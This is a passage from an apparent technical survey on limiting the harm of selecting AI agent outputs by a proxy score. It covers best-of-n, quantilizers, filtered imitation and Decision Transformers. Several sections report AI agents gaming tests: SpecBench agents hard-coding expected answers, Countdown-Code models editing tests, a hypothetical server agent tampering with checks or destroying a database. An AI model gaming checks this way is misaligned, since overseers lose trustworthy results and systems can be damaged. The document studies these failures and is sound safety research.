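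Huang and colleagues prove that for every n there are cases where the loss is about this large. For example, suppose 99% of rollouts are worth 0.5 and the rest are worth just over 0.4, but the scorer overrates the rest by 0.1 and so ranks them first. The average squared error is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which gives ε = 0.01. Best-of-100 returns an overrated rollout 63% of the time and loses about 0.06 on average, compared with 0.001 for a single draw.

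The best n balances the two terms and grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), which makes the regret proportional to ε^(2/3). No algorithm can guarantee a regret below ¼ × √C × ε, but best-of-n can't always get near this lower bound, whatever n we choose. If the scorer's error falls by a factor of 1,000, so does the bound, but the worst-case regret of best-of-n falls by a factor of only about 100.

### Average coverage and the maximum density ratio

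C differs from M in that it describes the policy we want to match rather than the method we run, and it is an average rather than a maximum. Suppose a comparator behaves like the base policy but reaches a brilliant solution in 1% of episodes, compared with 0.01% for the base policy. The comparator's maximum density ratio is 100, but its average is only about 2.

If the comparator's maximum ratio is also moderate, best-of-n does much better. When n is slightly larger than that maximum, its regret is proportional to ε, which is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

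The average density ratio limits harm much less tightly than the maximum does. For best-of-10, the average is 10²/19, or about 5.3. A policy with that average could destroy the database in up to 2.1% of jobs, compared with at most 0.1% for a policy with a maximum ratio of 10.

### Stopping the decline with rejection sampling

In best-of-n, n sets both how much computation the agent uses and how strongly it selects. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, has a separate parameter, β, for the strength of selection. The agent draws n rollouts and finds the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) equals 1. This expression is the target density ratio, which is zero below the cutoff and rises linearly above it. The agent then accepts each rollout with probability equal to its target ratio divided by the largest possible one, (R_max − λ)/β, and returns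 the first rollout it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns a fresh draw from the base policy.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The density ratio is zero up to the 80th percentile and climbs to 10 at the top, so M is 10. The mean percentile is 93.3, between 90.9 for best-of-10 and 95 for the quantilizer with the same M. The decline stops because extra rollouts do not raise M. They only make the estimate of λ more accurate and reduce the chance that none is accepted.

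For any β, the largest density ratio is at most about 1 + R_max/β. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 11, whereas a penalty on the KL divergence allows a ratio of up to about 22,000.

With the right β, InferenceTimePessimism has regret within a constant factor of the lower bound. But choosing that β requires knowing C and ε, and an engineer seldom knows either. The theorem also guarantees only a minimum level of performance, so an agent that starts above that level can still get worse as n grows.

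Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with n = 8,192. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model. OASST is a small reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and ARMO-RM is the largest of the four they tried.

| Base model | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-n | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
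| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak scorer, best-of-8,192 is worse than a single draw for every model. It helps a great deal with the strong scorer, ARMO-RM, though adding pessimism loses some of the gain. The difference comes from the answers with the very highest scores. On a sample problem, ARMO-RM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so a larger n could only help.

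The comparison somewhat favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept n fixed. They report that best-of-n does about as well when they also tune n. They expected this on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. On such tasks, the ideal comparator samples from the base policy's right answers without favoring any of them, so its average and maximum density ratios are equal, which is when best-of-n is near-optimal.

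### Tuning n

If the decline comes from too large an n, an engineer can look for the n at which it starts. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm for this, HedgeTune, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It takes a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles u. If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the average true reward of best-of-n is the integral of r(u) × n × u^(n−1) from 0 to 1. HedgeTune finds the n at which the derivative of this integral with respect to n is zero.

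Suppose the top-scoring 1% of the server agent's rollouts are worthless because the agent tampered with the checks, and every other rollout's value is its score percentile, written as a fraction. A single draw then has an average value of 0.49. If we keep the highest-scoring of several draws, the average peaks at 0.81 with nine or ten draws and falls to 0.36 with 100, which is worse than a single draw.

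Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as n changes, so a simple search can find the best n. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose only rollouts scoring between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01% succeed. Best-of-n then succeeds 56% of the time at n = 10, 10% at n = 1,000 and almost always at n = 100,000. The theorem does hold when the true reward rises and then falls as the score increases, which is the usual worry about a score that an agent can game.

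In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy disagree with the true reward on only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n for n of about 50 or more. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, no setting earned more true reward than the base policy itself.

### Selection among complete agent runs

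The experiments described so far selected single responses. Studies of complete agent runs use much smaller values of n because each run takes a lot of compute. They mostly find that selection helps less than it could, usually by comparing it with perfect selection, which counts a task as solved if any of the n runs solved it.

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) drew three complete coding runs for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and let the model that produced the runs choose among them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report similar figures for four runs on OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

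| Study | Agent | n | One run | Chosen run | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 82.2 |
| Zou and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 80.6 |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-5 | 4 | 62.6 | 66.5 | 74.7 |

The agents got between 6% and 32% of the gain available from perfect selection, and the improvement for MiniMax-M2.7 is within the noise. On Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues found that perfect selection among all runs on the leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks. They report a success rate of 86.5% with their own verifier. The room for improvement can be much larger for weaker agents. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), one Qwen model solved 22.6% of the tasks on the same benchmark when a run was picked at random, while perfect selection among 16 runs would have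 solved 51.4%.

The method of judging matters as much as the number of runs. With GPT-5 Mini on OSWorld, a judge that graded each of ten runs separately raised success only from 49.8% to 50.4%, and it did better with four runs than with ten. A judge that compared the same ten runs side by side reached 60.2%. However, this judge was biased toward some failed runs in which the agent did the work correctly in code and then overwrote it by clicking around on the screen, because these runs gave the judge more visible activity to read about.

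*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) reports a larger gain. GPT-5.4's score on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, rose from 52.3% with one run to 65.3% with 16. A model of the environment predicted the outcome of each candidate run, and the agent carried out only the winner in the real environment. This avoids needing 16 copies of the environment, but it weakens the guarantee on hidden costs. The candidates are sampled from the base policy in the modeled environment, so M ≤ n holds for the real one only if the predictions are accurate.

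### Runs that game the tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked directly for gaming by giving coding agents 30 large programming tasks with two sets of tests. The agents could see the first set, which checks each feature separately, but not the second, which checks the same features in combination. Almost all agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the expected answers.

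Of the three search strategies, keeping the version with the best visible score produced the largest gap for the agent Codex, while tree search produced the largest gap for OpenCode. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points under every strategy. Much of the gaming therefore comes from the agent rather than from selection. The agents also made new versions by improving earlier ones, so the candidates were not independent draws and the cap of n does not apply.

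### Common failures and rare disasters

All these studies measure average performance, which depends on common failures. The quantilizer's bound is of little use for these. If the base policy gets 30% of answers wrong, the bound for best-of-4 is 120%, which rules nothing out. The bound is useful for disasters that the base policy causes very rarely, and benchmarks of this size can hardly detect those.

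Suppose MiniMax-M2.7 destroyed a database in 1 of 10,000 runs, and the verifier always gave such a run the highest score. Best-of-3 would triple the rate, but 500 chosen runs would have only a 14% chance of including at least one such case. The benchmark would also have to check for the damage, because a run that fixes the bug and deletes an unrelated database still passes the tests.

Tuning n on average performance can therefore select an n that is far too large. Suppose the server agent's top-scoring 0.01% of rollouts destroy the database, and every other rollout is worth its percentile. If a disaster counts only as a failed job, worth 0, the best n is about 100. Average performance is then 0.98, but the agent destroys the database in 1% of jobs. If each disaster instead does 1,000 points of damage, the best n is 2. A calibration set would probably contain no disasters, so the engineer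 would see no reason to stop even at 100.

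## Imitating only the highest-scoring trajectories

Best-of-100 takes 100 rollouts for every job. A developer can instead do the selection once, during training, by collecting trajectories from the base policy, keeping the top fraction q by proxy score, and training a model to imitate those. The model learns to predict each action in a kept trajectory from everything that came before it. This kind of training is called behavioral cloning, or top-percent behavioral cloning when the trajectories are first filtered by score.

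For the server agent, the developer might collect 10,000 rollouts and train a model on the best 100. The model then needs one rollout per job, so after about 100 jobs this method has used the same number of rollouts as best-of-100, ignoring the compute used for training. The model can also act directly on the live servers, with no sandbox, and the 10,000 trajectories can be logs of work that engineers have already done.

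### Why step-by-step imitation can keep the bound

In a deterministic environment where every job starts the same way, a perfect imitator of the top fraction q is a q-quantilizer. This may seem odd, because the imitator chooses one action at a time, and selection at every step can push the density ratio up to 2^50. Here the ratios cancel instead. After a history h, the imitator takes action a with probability

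base(a | h) × P(top | h, a) / P(top | h),

where P(top | h) is the chance that a base rollout beginning with h ends in the top fraction. In a deterministic environment, h and a lead to exactly one next history, so the numerator at each step equals the denominator at the next. Over a whole episode, only the last numerator and the first denominator remain. The last numerator is 1 for any trajectory in the top fraction and the first denominator is q, so the density ratio is 1/q.

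*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives this product in a form that shows what happens when jobs differ. The first denominator becomes the chance of reaching the top fraction from a particular job's starting point, which can be far below q. Suppose half of the jobs are easy and half are hard, and the top 10% overall contains 19.9% of the easy rollouts but only 0.1% of the hard ones. On a hard job, the model imitates the top 0.1%, so M is 1,000 instead of 10. If the base policy destroys the database in 1 of 10,000 hard jobs, the bound on the model's chance of destroying it in a hard job is 10%. Ranking each job's rollouts only against each other brings M back to 10, but this requires several attempts at the same job, which ordinary work logs seldom contain.

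Filtering also leaves little data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound in which the error from limited data falls with the fourth root of the number of kept trajectories, so halving that error takes 16 times as many trajectories. Their simulated navigation datasets had 100 trajectories each, and one setting they tried kept the top 2%, or about two trajectories. They also show that matching the best possible policy may require a q that shrinks exponentially with the horizon.

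On most of the benchmark datasets, top-percent cloning did worse than methods that estimate the value of each state and can join the good parts of different trajectories. For a quantilizer, being unable to join trajectories is partly a protection, because the base policy may almost never produce the joined trajectory.

### From the filtered data to the trained model

A real dataset is only a sample from the base policy. Suppose the model reproduces its 100 kept rollouts exactly, each equally often. By the same argument as for a random pick from the top k of n, its expected disaster rate is at most 100 × 1/10,000, or 1%. But every future job depends on the same 10,000 rollouts. They have a 37% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the model never destroys the database. If they contain one and it is among the 100 kept, the model destroys the database in 1 of 100 jobs for as long as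 it is in use.

The developer can read all 100 trajectories, since there are so few, and delete the bad one before training, which removes the harm from every later job. With best-of-n, someone would have to check the selected trajectory for every job.

However, trained models generalize from their data, and may produce trajectories that the base policy never would. The usual training loss does little to prevent this, because it only measures how well the model predicts the kept data. Suppose no kept rollout destroys the database, but the trained model does so in 5% of jobs and otherwise imitates perfectly. Its loss is only 0.05 nats per rollout above the minimum, or 0.001 per step, which a developer would be unlikely to notice.

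### Carey's experiments

Carey tested this form of quantilizer on whole episodes in 2019, with human players as the base policy. The three environments were adapted from standard ones, and each had a flawed proxy score.

| Environment | True performance | Proxy score | Human trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | Finishing quickly | Position to the right, at every step | 901 |
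| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Staying up and moving forward | Average forward lean of the ankle | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball (an Atari game) | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Game score | 380 |

Carey played the Mountain Car episodes by hand and recorded the Hopper ones with a student volunteer in about four hours. The pinball games came from a public dataset. The quantilizers imitated the top-scoring fraction q of these trajectories. Carey describes using values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. The baselines were a model that imitated all the trajectories and a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximize the proxy score.

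The reinforcement-learning agents gamed the proxy in every environment. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in all three environments.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator.

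Video Pinball should have suited quantilizers best, because it is the only one of the three environments where Carey's theorems give a quantilizer a guarantee. They apply there because the hidden part of the reward is a penalty that can never be positive. But the guarantee covers only an exact quantilizer. To imitate the top 1% of the 380 games, a deep network had to learn to play from screen images using about four games. The proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, although it rose in the other two environments, so the pinball models evidently failed to learn what distinguished the best games. Even an exact quantilizer is not guaranteed to beat imitation, since the theorem only limits its losses.

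The quantilizer had no guarantee in Hopper, but conditions were better. The top 1% contained 38 trajectories, and human players who leaned forward tended to hop well. The quantilizer probably succeeded because the proxy was informative about human play. A cap on the density ratio can't explain the success, because there was none. The players could push each joint only fully forward, fully backward or not at all, while the trained agent applied the average of its predictions. No human trajectory contains such fractional forces, so strictly speaking M was infinite.

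The results agree with those of an earlier, simpler test. In the grid worlds of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, one tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but actually gave none, while the real goals gave 0.9. An agent that quantilized over states earned much more true reward than a standard optimizer, though its results varied more. Neither set of experiments tested the bound on rare disasters.

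### Training a model to match best-of-n

A model can also learn to imitate the samples that best-of-n selects. If it matched their distribution perfectly, it would keep the bound M ≤ n and need only one sample per job. Research on this has mostly used single text responses, but the same formulas apply to trajectories.

Gui and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model on the best of eight responses to each prompt. With unlimited data this gives exactly best-of-8, but in practice the model barely improved on the base policy. They then used the worst response as well. Under exact best-of-n, the log of the winner's probability relative to the loser's is higher than under the base policy by an average of

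(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is about 18 nats for n = 8. Training the model to reach this gap used the data much more efficiently.

However, the gap is weak evidence about M. In exact best-of-8, the winner's log probability rises by only about 1.2 nats on average, and almost all of the gap comes from making the loser less likely. A model can reach the same gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the loser falls further. The probability they lose must go to other responses, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones. Their final method, BoNBoN, adds the two losses, so the model must also keep the winners likely. It came close to the win rate of best-of-8 with little change in length, while other methods with similar win rates nearly doubled the length of responses. This is good evidence about typical responses, but a rare behavior could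 still have a density ratio far above 8.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) adds a loss that suits the guarantee better. Besides fitting the model to the winners, it penalizes the model's own responses when best-of-n would seldom return them. In principle, this penalty is infinite for anything that best-of-n never does, but training estimates it from the model's own samples, so a disaster that the model causes in 1 of 10,000 samples will seldom affect the estimate. The trained model approximates the average behavior of best-of-n but does not have a certified M.

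*BOND* also includes a version without a fixed n. Taking the best of n draws from a best-of-n distribution is the same as taking the best of n² draws from the original. The model can therefore learn best-of-2, become the new base policy, and learn best-of-2 again. Repeating this for ten complete rounds is equivalent to best-of-1,024.

In the practical version, J-BOND, the reference model follows the trained model continuously, so there is no fixed number of rounds and no fixed cap on M. Sessa and colleagues used it to fine-tune several of Google's open Gemma models. They report as an advantage that the KL divergence from the original model grows linearly during training. But KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so exponential growth in M would produce this linear increase.

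### Repeated rounds of filtering

Filtering compounds in the same way. The top 10% of the top 10% is the top 1% of the original distribution, so M can reach q^(−m) after m rounds of filtering and retraining at fraction q. Three rounds at 10% allow an M of 1,000, and the server agent could then destroy the database in up to 10% of jobs. A fourth round raises that bound to 100%, which makes it useless.

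A single filter at 0.1% has the same M as three rounds at 10%, but keeping 100 trajectories takes 100,000 rollouts with the single filter and only 3,000 with three rounds. Repetition therefore makes extreme selection more practical. It also makes the overall M easier to overlook, because each new model is at most ten times as likely as its predecessor to produce any given trajectory.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when users repeatedly pick one of K generated images and the next generator is trained on their picks. They prove that if this continues, the generator ends up producing only the highest-reward images that the original could produce. In one experiment, they trained a generator on ten kinds of object and rewarded images that a classifier recognized as airplanes.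 The output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the object, and the mix of objects still became increasingly uneven.

Adding original data in every round can stop the compounding. If a share α of each training set comes from the base policy and selection multiplies any probability by at most K, then

M after the round ≤ α + (1 − α) × K × (M before the round).

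This stays bounded if α is greater than 1 − 1/K. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the process then converges to a single distribution. It is an open question whether it always converges with less original data.

For a 10% filter, K is 10, so more than 90% of the data must be original. If only 50% is original and destroying the database gets the highest score, the agent's disaster rate rises from 0.01% to 1.4% after three rounds, 35% after five and 50% after six. With 95% original data, M never exceeds 1.9, but the agent's mean percentile is only about 52. A single filter with the same M, which keeps the top 53%, reaches a mean percentile of 74. Mixing in original data is therefore a safe but very inefficient way to repeat the selection.

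### Whether gradual drift is safer

Online generative modeling is a proposal to repeat the selection deliberately. A model first learns from human trajectories labeled with their scores. The developer then conditions it on a score at the 95th percentile of those seen so far, adds its rollouts to the training data, and retrains. The target rises as scores improve. Each step resembles a quantilizer, but the base policy changes with each retraining. If each round samples from the top 5% and replaces the old data with the model's own rollouts, M can reach 20, then 400, then 8,000.

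Such a model may still be safer than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It explores by varying behavior that resembles what people do, so its new strategies may be easier to predict. The model will rarely use a harmful strategy at first, and the strategy may take many rounds to become common, so people could notice it and give it low scores before then. The developer can also slow the drift, for example by keeping half of the training data human-generated. But deception or tampering with a score may differ only slightly from good behavior, and in that case could spread suddenly.

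The arithmetic supports the argument for gradual drift only if the filter is mild and someone is checking. If each round imitates the top 5%, the frequency of a top-scoring disaster rises from 1 in 10,000 episodes to 1 in 500, then 1 in 25, then 4 in 5. Someone who reads 1,000 rollouts after each round would expect to see two disasters after the first round and 40 after the second, and would have to act before the third. If each round imitates the top half, reaching 4 in 5 takes thirteen rounds. With either filter, reading rollouts helps only if the harm is visible in them.

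*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast a rare behavior can spread when training continues to reward it. Language models had to build a target number out of given numbers, and could cheat by editing the test or the problem. The training data came from a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers kept every attempt that passed the test, about 15,600 out of 16,000, and 1.2% of these had cheated. After imitating the kept attempts, the trained models almost never cheated. But under reinforcement learning on the test result, most began to cheat within 100 steps, and two reached rates of 80 to 90%. Neither of those two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. One model, Llama 3.1-8B, hardly cheated even after imitation.

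Like repeated filtering, the reinforcement learning used here repeatedly rewards a model's own high-scoring attempts. The best time to intervene was before any training, when the cheating was still visible in about 190 of the kept attempts. After the models had imitated those attempts, a test of the models' behavior would have found almost no cheating.

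## Asking a return-conditioned model for a modest return

Filtering discards most of the data, but a return-conditioned model learns from every trajectory. It is trained on each trajectory together with its return, and afterwards the user can ask it for a particular return.

### How a Decision Transformer works

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known model of this kind, which is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The researchers turn each recorded trajectory into a sequence with three items per step: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode, which the developer can compute because the episode is already over. The network takes in the most recent steps (30 in most of the Atari games they tested) and learns to predict the action at each one.

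Suppose 40 checks cover the company's servers, and all of them fail when a job starts. The server agent earns a point when a check begins to pass and loses one when a check stops passing, so its return is the number of checks that pass at the end. To ask for 30 passing checks, the user sets the first return-to-go to 30. The model picks an action, the agent carries it out, and the user's program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go. If two checks now pass, the next return-to-go is 28. The request stays the same, because an agent with 2 points needs 28 more to finish with 30. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model responds to the actual rewards and states at every step rather than writing out a full plan at the start.

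The transformer matters less than the return-to-go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small conventional network trained the same way matched the Decision Transformer on most of the robot-locomotion tasks in D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data.

Learning from every trajectory helps most when data is scarce. With 1% of the available recordings of the Atari game Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. A model that imitated only the top 10% of those recordings scored 28.5. On robot tasks with plenty of data, the two methods did about equally well.

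### Exactly r or at least r

The analysis from here on assumes that the world is deterministic, every job starts the same way, and the model has learned perfectly. A model asked for return r then works like the perfect imitator of the top fraction, except that it conditions on a total return of exactly r. The step-by-step ratios cancel in the same way, so after any history h the density ratio so far is P(r | h)/P(r), where P(r | h) is the chance that a base rollout beginning with h ends with a total return of r. A full trajectory therefore has a density ratio of 1/P(r) if its return is r, and 0 otherwise. In a random environment, the step-by-step ratios need not cancel, and the bound can fail.

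A quantilizer instead conditions on a return of *at least* some threshold. If the threshold is r, its maximum density ratio M is 1/P(at least r). This is never larger than the M for requesting exactly r, because every rollout that scores exactly r also scores at least r. The quantilizer's average return is also never lower than that of the exact request.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a low target leads the model to imitate mediocre trajectories and that a high one can take it outside its training data. A target in the middle can also be a problem, because a modest return can be rare. Suppose the checks come in two batches, so that most base rollouts pass either about 20 checks or nearly all 40, and only 0.5% pass exactly 30. Asking for 30 then gives an M of 200, compared with 10 for sampling from the top 10%.

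The difference matters if the rare return has a bad cause. Suppose the base policy destroys the database in 1 of 10,000 episodes by stopping halfway through a migration, and this always leaves 30 checks passing. One of the 50 episodes that end at 30 is then a disaster, so an agent always conditioned on a return of 30 destroys the database in 2% of its jobs. The top-10% quantilizer would destroy it in at most 0.1% of jobs, whatever return those episodes received.

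A finer score raises M for exact requests. If there are 1,000 equally common returns, every request has an M of 1,000, even a request for the median. If returns are continuous, each exact value has probability zero. In practice, a trained network treats nearby returns alike, so in effect it conditions on a band of returns whose width nobody has chosen.

One advantage of modest requests is that they exclude the highest-scoring rollouts, where an agent is most likely to have tampered with the checks. A user can keep this advantage and avoid rare returns by choosing a band of percentiles. Sampling from rollouts between the 80th and 90th percentiles gives an M of 10, the same as sampling from the top 10%. The mean percentile falls from 95 to 85, but no rollout from the top tenth can appear. This is a sensible trade for a user who suspects that the best scores are fake.

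### Drawing the target at random

A return-conditioned model can reproduce the quantilizer exactly if the user draws the target at random. For each job, the user draws r from the top fraction q of the base policy's returns, in proportion to how often they occur, and then asks for r. Each target in this range has probability P(r)/q, and given that target, each matching trajectory has probability P(τ)/P(r). Hence

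Q(τ) = (P(r)/q) × (P(τ)/P(r)) = P(τ)/q.

Rare returns no longer cause trouble, because the agent seldom asks for them. With q = 0.1, a return that occurs in 0.5% of base rollouts is the target in 5% of jobs. Asking for that return makes each matching trajectory 200 times as likely as under the base policy, but the agent does so in only 5% of jobs, so the overall ratio to the base policy is 10.

With a log of 10,000 base rollouts, the user can pick one of the best 1,000 at random and ask the model for that rollout's return. This needs only one new rollout per job. The user should draw a new target for each job, because an unlucky draw reused for a year is a fixed target with an M of 200.

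Within a job, however, the agent should keep the same target and lower it only by the rewards it receives. If it redraws the target at every step from the top 10% of returns still possible, it repeats the selection each time, so the probability of an action can rise tenfold at each step and M can reach 10^50 over 50 steps. Redrawing is safe only if the agent keeps the original cutoff for the total return.

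When jobs differ in difficulty, the user needs the distribution of returns for the job at hand. A model that predicts returns as well as actions can estimate this distribution, even if the logs contain only one attempt at each job, but Chen and colleagues' model predicts only actions.

### Three ways of asking

The simplest request is a fixed return that the user would be happy with. This resembles satisficing, which means settling for a good enough outcome. The user can also target a percentile, as in online generative modeling, but this is quantilizing only if they draw from all the returns above that percentile. A request for the exact return at the 95th percentile has the M of that single return.

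The third option is to draw the target with a preference for high returns. If we rescale returns to run from 0 to 1, the user draws r with probability proportional to P(r) × exp(κr), where κ sets the strength of the preference. The resulting distribution over trajectories is

Q*(τ) = P(τ) × exp(κR(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the trajectory's return and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is KL-regularized optimization, because Q* maximizes expected return minus 1/κ times the KL divergence from the base policy. To see this, note that for any distribution Q the objective equals (log Z − KL(Q ‖ Q*))/κ, which is largest when Q is Q*.

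With exponential weighting, M depends on how the returns are spread. If κ is 10 and returns are spread evenly, M is only about 10. But suppose ordinary rollouts all have a rescaled return of 0.2, and the 1 in 10,000 that destroy the database score 1.0 because checks on an empty database always pass. Each disaster then has about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary rollout, and the agent destroys the database in 23% of jobs. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so in 0.1% of jobs, because its weights don't depend on how far the top scores exceed the others.

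The three requests also differ when a developer repeatedly retrains the model on its own rollouts. Once the model always achieves the fixed return r, asking for r again changes nothing. With either of the other two, each round of retraining applies further selection.

| Request | Corresponds to | M after one round | M after m rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed return r | Satisficing | 1/P(r) | 1/P(r) |
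| Return drawn from the top q | Quantilizing | 1/q | Up to 1/q^m |
| Return drawn with weight exp(κr) | KL-regularized optimization | Up to e^κ | Up to e^(mκ) |

### Weighted returns in Atari games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum et al., 2022) used exponential weighting to play 41 Atari games with one model. The training data came from agents at every stage of learning, from beginner to expert, so plain imitation would have given a mixture of good and bad play. The model first predicts a probability for each possible return from −20 to 100. The program raises the probabilities of high returns, with κ = 10 across the full range, and samples a return. The model then chooses an action to match that return. By the paper's chosen average, the agent reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the training data, and it beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games.

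With κ = 10, the highest return gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of the lowest, so M can approach 22,000. The program draws a new target at every step. This does no harm here if the model is exact and the world is deterministic, though it would be dangerous for a quantilizer. Each action's probability is multiplied by the ratio of the average weight after the action to the average weight before it. When these ratios are multiplied over the episode, the intermediate averages cancel, leaving exp(κR)/Z. But Lee and colleagues drop the least likely returns and actions at each step, so the formula describes their agent only approximately.

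They found that sampling 128 returns and asking the model for the highest worked about as well. If the program did this only once, at the start of the episode, an exact model would reproduce best-of-128 with a single rollout, and M would be at most 128. But the program does this at every step. Each step can raise an action's probability by a factor of up to 128, and these factors do not cancel across steps, so the only general limit on M over 50 steps is 128^50.

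### Requested and achieved returns

All of this assumes that the model delivers the return the user requests. Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on some, but later measurements are much less favorable.

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested models on recordings of four simulated robots. For each dataset, they chose seven evenly spaced targets, from the bottom 5% of recorded returns to the top 5%, and ran 100 episodes per target with each of three trained copies of the model. The table gives the average gap between requested and achieved return, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. RADT, their own model, processes the return-to-go separately so that the network can't ignore it.

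| Source of the recordings | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's whole training history | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| A mediocre policy and an expert one | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| A mediocre policy only | 28.5 | 20.0 |

A model that always produced a return of 50, whatever return was requested, would have an average gap of 28.6. The Decision Transformer was no more accurate than that on the recordings of a single mediocre policy. Most of those recordings have similar returns, so many of the seven targets fall where there is little data. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the worst results, which even RADT did not avoid, to this uneven distribution.

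They also examined the Decision Transformer's attention on one task and found that it attended almost entirely to states and very little to the return-to-go. The agent kept earning reward after reaching its target, so the return-to-go fell far below zero. Overshooting is the wrong kind of error for someone who deliberately asks for a modest return. In the Atari game Qbert, the average gap between the target and the actual return was 184, so the agent often finished far outside the range of targets.

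Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, requested returns up to expert level, even when the recordings contained none that high. They ran 30 episodes per target and measured the root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved returns, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Averaged over nine datasets, the gap was 21.4 for the Decision Transformer, 18.6 for RADT, and 9.0 for their own model, Q-ALIGN DT. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, most of the older models behaved almost the same whatever return was requested.

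RADT looks much worse in this test. On the recordings of HalfCheetah's training history, Tanaka and colleagues measured a gap of 1.8 for RADT and 7.2 for the Decision Transformer, but Yang and Zhang measured 50.2 for RADT and 30.9 for the Decision Transformer. The two studies use different scales and error measures, but the choice of targets probably explains most of the reversal. Tanaka and colleagues requested only returns inside the recorded range, and a model that responds well to those requests can still fail when asked for returns outside it.

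Q-ALIGN DT adds a second network that estimates how much return will follow each action. Training penalizes the model if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated return, or the reverse. This makes requests more reliable, but Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealized assumptions, an extremely high request makes the model choose the action with the highest estimate. The model is then a maximizer, with no useful cap on M.

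In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deleted the highest-return trajectories from two robot datasets to create a range of returns with few examples. Their method, Doctor, proposes several actions at each step, estimates the return that would follow each one, and takes the action whose estimate is closest to the target. Doctor matched the requested returns more closely than the Decision Transformer did, both in the thinned-out range and near or above the highest remaining return. On three other datasets, removing the selection step increased the average gap between target and achieved return from 16.2 to 26.2, from 10.4 to 12.9, and from 12.0 to 28.6.

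Even Doctor overshot a low target return. Pei and colleagues show one run for each of three targets in a maze where the agent earns more for staying near a goal. Targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2, so the lowest target had by far the largest error.

### What a gap implies for M

In a deterministic world, an exact model always achieves the requested return. Any gap between the requested and achieved returns therefore proves that the model has not learned the right distribution, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of the danger. A model that imitates the base policy whatever return is requested has a large gap and an M of 1. That may be roughly what happened on HalfCheetah, where the Decision Transformer scored 42.6 on the recordings of the mediocre policy and plain imitation scored 43.1.

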